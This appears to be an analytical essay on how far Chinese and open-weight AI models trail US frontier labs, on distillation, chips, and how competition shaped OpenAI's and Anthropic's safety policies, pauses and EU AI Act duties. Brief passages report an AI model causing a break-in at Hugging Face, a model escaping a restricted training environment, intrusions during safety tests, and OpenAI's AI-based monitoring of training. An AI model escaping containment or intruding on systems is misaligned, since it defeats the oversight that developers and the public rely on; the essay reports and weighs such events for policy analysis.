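Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with the leading US models in July. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), claimed more than those results showed. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind and guessed six.

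K3 trailed the strongest American models by more in hacking than in general ability. In joint tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes also tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious result, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. Potential targets such as hospitals therefore had more time to prepare for attacks than one would expect from K3's general scores.

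Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis made the index harder by adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. K3.1 Pro now ranks twelfth with 47 points, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026). The three American leaders are at least 15 points ahead, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon at 62 each. Newer American models explain part of the drop, but the harder tests probably also exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed.

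The gap still looks short, however, when measured in days. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind.

| Estimate | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
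| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

In April 2024, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B scored 121 on Epoch's index, while the original GPT-4, released 13 months earlier, scored 126. Mistral has since caught up a good deal. The company said its Large 4 was the best open model when it was released in October 2026. If so, Mistral was then no further behind the leaders than the top Chinese open-weight developers were.

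### Why the real gap may be larger

Epoch gives reason to think its own estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at raising public scores. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so an interested party, suspected the same of Kimi K3 because he found it brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort, where it typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

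Epoch's other reason is that closed developers don't always release their best models. When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, the best publicly available model was no longer the best in existence. The lag between released models is the right measure for customers, but a government that wants to know who will first build a dangerous model needs the lag between unreleased ones, which outsiders can't compute.

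The estimates can also understate what rivals can do. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models because it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, so the model's hacking scores understate what the company can build. MiniMax's M4 is too new to be included in any of these estimates.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. A four-month lag amounts to about 5 points when progress is 14 points a year, and about 9 if progress doubles in speed. Mowshowitz wrote in July that the gap had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now". This may be why K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth despite being only 93 days behind.

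### Customers and prices

Most business work doesn't need the best model, so a rival can win customers even when its models are several months behind. In mid-July 2026, open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, reached nearly a fifth of all tokens on OpenRouter within a year of releasing its first models.

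The rivals' main attraction is price. UK AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task, about 60% less than Claude Opus 4.6 at $15.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 98% less than Claude Opus 4.5 at $12.50. The discount seems to shrink as a model gets closer to the frontier. Kimi K3 cost only 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, the American model it narrowly beat in one popular ranking.

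OpenRouter's figures overstate how much money the Chinese developers make. They count tokens, so a cheap model that summarises a million documents outranks an expensive one that designs a drug. They also cover only OpenRouter's users, who are developers who can switch models easily, and leave out large companies, which often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that open models had about 11% of business use and Chinese ones about 1%, but that estimate is a year old, and Menlo has a stake in the result because it invests in Anthropic. Z.ai's revenue was also small, at $105 million for 2025, though CAISI notes that it had doubled every year since 2022.

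OpenRouter's data also omit most use inside China and all use of open weights on people's own machines. Download counts cover some of this use, but they don't measure the number of users, because one company's automated system may download the same model hundreds of times and one copy on a hosting service may serve thousands of people.

Rivals can also take a lot of revenue from the leaders while earning only a small share themselves. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of business queries. Suppose a company used to send 100 queries to a closed model at $1 each, and now sends 95 of them to an open model at 2 cents each. The open model's host earns $1.90, while the closed developer's income from that customer falls from $100 to $5. Real losses should be smaller, because nobody would have paid $1 for many of the queries that now go to cheap models.

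These rivals therefore mostly put pressure on the price of ordinary work. That can still affect safety, because income from ordinary work helps pay for testing. But a customer with a very hard problem has little reason to switch to a model that is several months behind, so an American developer that delays a frontier model by two months is more likely to lose that customer to another American developer than to DeepSeek.

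American companies also benefit from using foreign models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models, including Moonshot's.

### What distillation copies

Distillation lets a developer use a stronger model, the teacher, to improve its own, the student. A typical project works like this:

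1. The developer collects questions or tasks that the student handles badly.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, including any reasoning or computer code.
3. It checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and throws out the bad ones.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the parameters so that the student becomes more likely to produce what the teacher produced.

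The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which tells the developer which of them to reinforce.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University distilled OpenAI's o1 on a small scale in 2024. They selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found this and similar cases in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. But distillation requires a capable model to start from, and it doesn't transfer everything the teacher model can do.

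Distillation is common everywhere and generally legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The dispute is mostly about scale and deception. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check these numbers. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, the company that critics name most often, was responsible for about 1% of the total, though 150,000 is still many times what the Shanghai researchers used.

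When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials answered that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific.

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled".

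The American crackdown on distillation is starting to provide better evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on it. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective defences against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers are now rushing to distil Google's latest models instead. Their effort suggests that distillation is useful to them, but it doesn't show how much of their progress comes from it.

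### Chips

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in test scores. A commonly cited estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, calculated this in December 2025 from projections of each company's chip production and the performance of each chip. He expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027, and used the result to argue for keeping export controls.

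The 4% forecast covers only two manufacturers, and Chinese developers have more computing power than it suggests. They also use chips from other Chinese makers, legally bought Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and rented ones. The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or major source of supply.

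Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ calculations to train V4 Pro and that OpenAI used nearly seven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. GPT-5 came out about eight months before V4 Pro, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek may therefore have reached a level similar to GPT-5's with a fraction of the computing power. Later developers often need less computing power because methods improve, and distillation may also have helped.

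The New York Times reported that one firm ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad by requiring licences. People who spoke to Reuters said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027 or beyond for the same reason. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) raises the possibility of a lag of up to nine months.

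Meituan, a food-delivery company, is evidence that some Chinese developers can manage without Nvidia, though they may still rely on American models. It trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of June 2026 the model was in OpenRouter's top three. But in February, Meituan researchers had co-written a paper that used an OpenAI model's plans to train a smaller model.

### If the leaders slowed down

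If followers rely partly on what leaders produce, slowing the leaders should slow the followers too. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if American developers slowed.

Let the lead be L months, and suppose leaders and followers normally advance at the same rate. A share b of the followers' progress depends on new work by the leaders. If the leaders slow to a fraction v of full speed, the followers slow to (1 − b) + bv. The gap then closes at a rate of (1 − b)(1 − v), and the followers draw level after

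L / [(1 − b)(1 − v)] months.

With a lead of six months, the results are:

| Borrowed share of followers' progress | Months to draw level if leaders stop | Months to draw level if leaders go at half speed | Lead lost in a two-month stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 2 months |
| One third | 9 | 18 | 1.3 months |
| One half | 12 | 24 | 1 month |
| Two thirds | 18 | 36 | 0.7 months |

If half of the followers' progress comes from the leaders' work, leaders who delay their own progress by two months lose only one month of their lead. Racing is also less rewarding, because the leaders' extra progress helps the followers too.

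The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. In this formula, those estimates imply a borrowed share between one third and two thirds. That share is only as reliable as the one-year estimate, which is a judgement by forecasters who favour slowing down.

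The formula probably understates how quickly the leaders would lose their lead by stopping, because followers could keep learning from existing models for some time. If a developer six months behind kept its full speed until it was two months behind, then dropped to half speed, it would cover the first four months of the gap in four months and the last two in another four. It would draw level after eight months, instead of the twelve it would take at half speed throughout. Followers' reliance on copying protects the leaders more against being overtaken than against being caught, since a follower that has drawn level has nobody left to copy.

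Some of what China gets from the United States doesn't depend on how fast American models improve. Besides distillation, tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips, purchased training environments and researchers who return from American companies. A slowdown does little to reduce these other three. Theft is a separate danger, because American companies are far from secure against governments, according to the AI Futures Project. It thinks that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead later.

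The argument is also much weaker for a company acting alone. If Anthropic stops and Google doesn't, Chinese developers can learn from Gemini, as many already do. Only a slowdown that covers all the developers of the best models would reduce how much followers can learn from them.

A developer that holds back a finished model, like the one in the hospital example, is in a better position than one that stops research. Rivals can't distil the model until they can use it, and the developer can keep working on the next one. Anthropic said that MiniMax, during its distillation campaign, switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, delaying a release by two months can delay the progress a follower makes through distillation by as much, though the developer also loses two months of sales.

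Two findings would count against the idea that slower leaders mean slower followers. If the defences against distillation hold through 2027, including at Google, and Chinese models still keep pace on unpublished tests, little of their progress can come from copying American models. The idea would also be weaker if Chinese developers repeatedly reached new abilities before any American model had them, since they couldn't have copied those abilities. If Chinese developers do slow down, the cause will be harder to identify because the new chip rule took effect just as the defences were improving. Developers like Meituan could help separate the two causes, since they train on Chinese chips and the rule shouldn't affect them much. If they slow down too, lost access to American models is the likelier explanation.

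A short pause by the leading labs would not show how much their rivals depend on them. After a two-month pause, the lead should shrink by two months if followers borrow nothing from the leaders, and by one month if they borrow half of their progress. Epoch's estimates of the lag vary by more than that one-month difference, depending on how it defines the lag.

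## Whether competition has changed what careful developers do

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in the second half of 2026, although their rivals were only months behind. Both had also stated in writing that they could take less care if others did. The best evidence on whether rivals have made careful developers less careful is those developers' promises, their actions, and which competitors they were worried about at the time. A company may also cut its testing for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as faster tests or a staff shortage.

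### Promises about rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that a race in the late stages of building AGI would leave no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. The promise covers only rivals that OpenAI considers careful. OpenAI and Anthropic now both expect AI to automate much of AI research, but neither has offered to stop competing with the other.

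OpenAI dealt with careless rivals in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, it might adjust its own requirements. It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
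- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions are less strict than they look. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 50%. Attackers can use the rival's model, so OpenAI could relax its own safeguards to block only 60% without adding much to the overall risk, and they would still be stronger than the rival's. The most careless developer would in effect set the standard for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

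OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and any use should be visible because the clause requires public acknowledgement. The framework was still in force in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach in May and applied it to GPT-6 Astra in September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is preparing a new version.

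Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of certain safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

Both companies evidently expected that careless rivals might make their own caution harder to justify. Neither clause names a rival, and neither is evidence that the company has become less careful.

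### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further and removed a promise to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted dangerous abilities into levels and matched each level with safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Pausing was still the default in the October 2024 version, but in a footnote Anthropic allowed itself to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

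Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In version 3.0, the company separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to make a strong case that not even a leading state could steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, study how its models behave, get better at attacking its own safeguards, and publish the results. It could keep all these promises and still fall short of its own recommendation, and its policy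 would not necessarily require it to stop.

It did keep some promises that don't depend on competitors, including one to maintain or improve its existing protections against people with basic scientific training who want help making chemical or biological weapons. It also added risk reports on its models, due every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals that it will grade itself on.

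Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in a post published the same day. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, no company could probably implement some of the stronger safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thought that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

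Rivals make these problems harder to deal with, though they do not directly cause any of them. A developer with no competitors could wait when a test was unclear or a security standard was unreachable. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan similarly told Time magazine that it made little sense to commit unilaterally if competitors were racing ahead.

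Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) repeats those words. By its own account, then, Anthropic weakened its promise because of rivals it expected to face, none of which it names. This is good evidence that competition shaped a leading developer's safety policy, but weak evidence about Mistral or DeepSeek in particular. Anthropic's explanation is also the only evidence of its motives, so outsiders can't tell how much the prospect of losing revenue by pausing influenced its decision.

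Anthropic's best defence is that it passed up an easier and less honest option. It had left its highest safety levels largely undefined, so it could have kept the promise to pause and defined those levels to be easy to meet. Instead, it admitted that it might not meet them. It also remains free to pause, and it added a sentence saying so in April after readers found the February text unclear on this point (Anthropic, 2026).

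But Anthropic was always free to pause. The promise mattered much more than that freedom because it would have applied even when pausing would hurt the company. A recruit who joined because of the promise, or a legislator who took it as proof that the industry could restrain itself, can no longer count on it when they most need it.

### The appendix on competitors

Anthropic replaced the old promise with an appendix of commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The two strongest apply only to a "highly capable" model. In the July version, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

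| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
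| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| At least one competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can't argue strongly that the risk is contained | No commitment to delay |

The commitments in the first three rows come from Anthropic's appendix. The last row shows the case the appendix leaves out, in which a rival is careless. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot were all a few months from a highly capable model. If OpenAI could show that its model was safe and Moonshot couldn't, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because its commitment applies only when every such competitor is careful.

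The appendix doesn't distinguish between American and Chinese developers or between open and closed models. Its test is whether a competitor will "soon" have a highly capable model, but Anthropic doesn't define "soon". Most estimates put the best Chinese developers three to eight months behind, so they would probably count if it means within a year and probably wouldn't if it means within two months. In the second case, Anthropic's obligations would depend almost entirely on OpenAI, Google and perhaps xAI.

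Anthropic has promised in writing to use its lead for safety when it is ahead, which partly answers people who doubt that a leader would ever do so. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement.

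The new policy does make it easier to detect when Anthropic is using competition as an excuse. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the industry's models is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These rules should eventually produce better evidence on the racing argument than any now available, because Anthropic would have to explain how its rivals had influenced a particular decision.

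### Shorter tests and late reports

The strongest reports that competition has reduced care are about OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models. A person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI among the rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework, with the clause about careless rivals, shortly after these reports.

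OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Automated tests can run thousands of questions overnight, and a company that releases models more often can reuse much of its earlier work. But automation does little to help if testers don't yet know what to ask, and some faults take time to find. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into testing.

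The reports are weakened by their reliance on anonymous sources, but they link a specific reduction in care to specific competitors, all of them American. Two were building closed models, and Google was fairly careful by industry standards. If the reports are right, OpenAI cut its testing time in a race that would have gone on without any Chinese developers.

Google's late safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's missing report for Grok 4 are harder to interpret. Google said it considered the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Both companies released models before publicly explaining how they had tested them. Pressure from competitors could explain this, but so could a belief that such reports don't matter, and no public evidence connects either decision to a competitor.

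According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the newspaper is right, OpenAI could have reorganised its staff without doing less testing.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence to the contrary. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's framework. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, reports 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. By 18 August, some of that work had restarted, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

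The break-in happened partly because OpenAI did not take enough care. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI already had tools for detecting what a model intended to do, but had underestimated the model and did not use them in that test. Researchers took about a week to discover what had happened. Altman attributed the pause to a series of research findings, including signs of misalignment, and not to any one event. The company moved many researchers and a lot of computing power to alignment and monitoring.

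OpenAI now uses other AI models to monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work would otherwise need. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to make its models more capable, so the trade-off between safety and speed described in the formal models is real in this case, although 20% is far from prohibitive.

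OpenAI slowed some of its training even though it was under pressure to grow. 刘 cites reports that investors were disappointed with its revenue, which had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. They wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, whose revenue for the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion. The competitor that most worried these investors was therefore an American company with a closed model and the best score on the AI Safety Index.

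OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably helped, because it requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, though it could have reinterpreted the rule or decided that Astra fell short. This is some evidence that a developer can follow a written framework under commercial pressure, even if the framework allows an exception when rivals are careless.

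It is uncertain how much OpenAI lost by pausing. When Altman announced the pause, he said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra within about a month. Demand then grew so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it lacked computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company short of chips loses less by postponing a large training run, since it can use those chips to serve customers.

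Sceptics quoted by 刘 went further and suspected that OpenAI's pause was a marketing exercise, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They had no proof, but outsiders cannot easily rule it out. The break-in is not in doubt, because Hugging Face's own staff investigated it. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would have paused for as long without a public embarrassment.

In September Altman told staff that OpenAI was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Later that month the company paused training again, this time on its own, after a model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*). OpenAI evidently wanted its rivals to slow down too, but it didn't wait for their agreement before responding to an accident.

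### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions during safety tests of its models in July, according to 刘, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

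*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists the delay as one of several measures. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in recent months. It had held back the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, and had limited the use of one model inside the company until it had tested it further. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to improve later ones.

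Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On those figures, the delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers, so Anthropic mainly risked falling behind OpenAI or Google.

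The true cost is probably lower. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some, but far from all, of the delay. Customers may not notice anything for months, because the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

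Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's could also check, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. METR had already examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before, though the company was still moving much faster than in 2025.

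The 14-day wait matters less. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h, but that the driver needs to stop.

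Häggström's criticism is about whether the measures are sufficient. Even if they are far from sufficient, they may still count against a strong version of the racing argument, in which competition prevents a careful developer from slowing down at all. Anthropic slowed down without an agreement, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause.

Investors didn't seem to object. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and the price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is poor evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and the essay gave investors other things to react to. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a growing number of warnings from executives and researchers, as well as calls in Washington for new restrictions. In that climate, a reputation for caution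 may be worth money, so a company may gain something by slowing down first.

### Which rivals did the pressing

The evidence for each case names different competitors, and some of it names none.

| Case | Change in care | Who the evidence names | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, reported in 2025 | Less time for testing | Meta, Google and xAI | Unnamed insiders; OpenAI credits more efficient tests |
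| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Late or missing safety reports | No one | The dates are public, but the motives are not |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Weaker promise | Unnamed developers, and governments that were slow to act | Anthropic's stated reasons only |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | More care | Investors who wanted it to catch up with Anthropic pressed against it | OpenAI's stated reasons, plus an incident that outsiders confirmed |
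| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | More care | American rivals, and Chinese ones further behind | Anthropic's stated reasons only |

Chinese developers have had some effect on timing. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the most direct statement by the head of a leading American developer that a Chinese open-weight model had made the company hurry. But OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, about when Altman had promised it before R1 appeared, and published a safety report with it. His remark is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure from DeepSeek, but it only weakly supports the claim that OpenAI tested less as a result.

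Chinese competition may also limit how long American developers are willing to wait. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a full pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic felt able to delay because better defences against distillation had set Chinese developers back. If he is right, the threat from China had previously discouraged such delays. Amodei doesn't give this as a reason, and he may have delayed simply because AI had become more dangerous.

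OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the clearest case of Chinese open-weight models factoring into a safety decision, because the company judged the added risk by comparison with them. If Chinese developers had released nothing, the same test results would have been a stronger argument for keeping the weights private. But OpenAI also postponed the release to run more safety tests, while Chinese developers kept publishing competing models.

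## Whether rivals can be bound by rules or agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed some of their work by weeks. They would more easily accept a year's delay if Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek had to wait too. European law already requires Mistral to test its most powerful models, and requires the same of foreign companies that offer such models in Europe. The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI risks, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build or release.

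### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. It covers Mistral and OpenAI, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot if they offer their models in Europe.

Every provider must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, write technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category.

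Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company can't avoid testing a very powerful model by giving it away. The compute threshold for systemic risk may matter a good deal for Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ calculations, so a small error could decide whether the model is presumed to have systemic risk.

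Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so its maximum fine would exceed a tenth of a year's revenue. But unlike Mistral, a company with no staff or assets in Europe could refuse to pay.

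Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but the Commission has to work harder to check whether they meet them.

The Commission can do much less once weights are public. It can order the developer to take them down and pressure European companies that host them, but it can't recall the copies. The law also mostly doesn't cover people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally becomes responsible for it only if the retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

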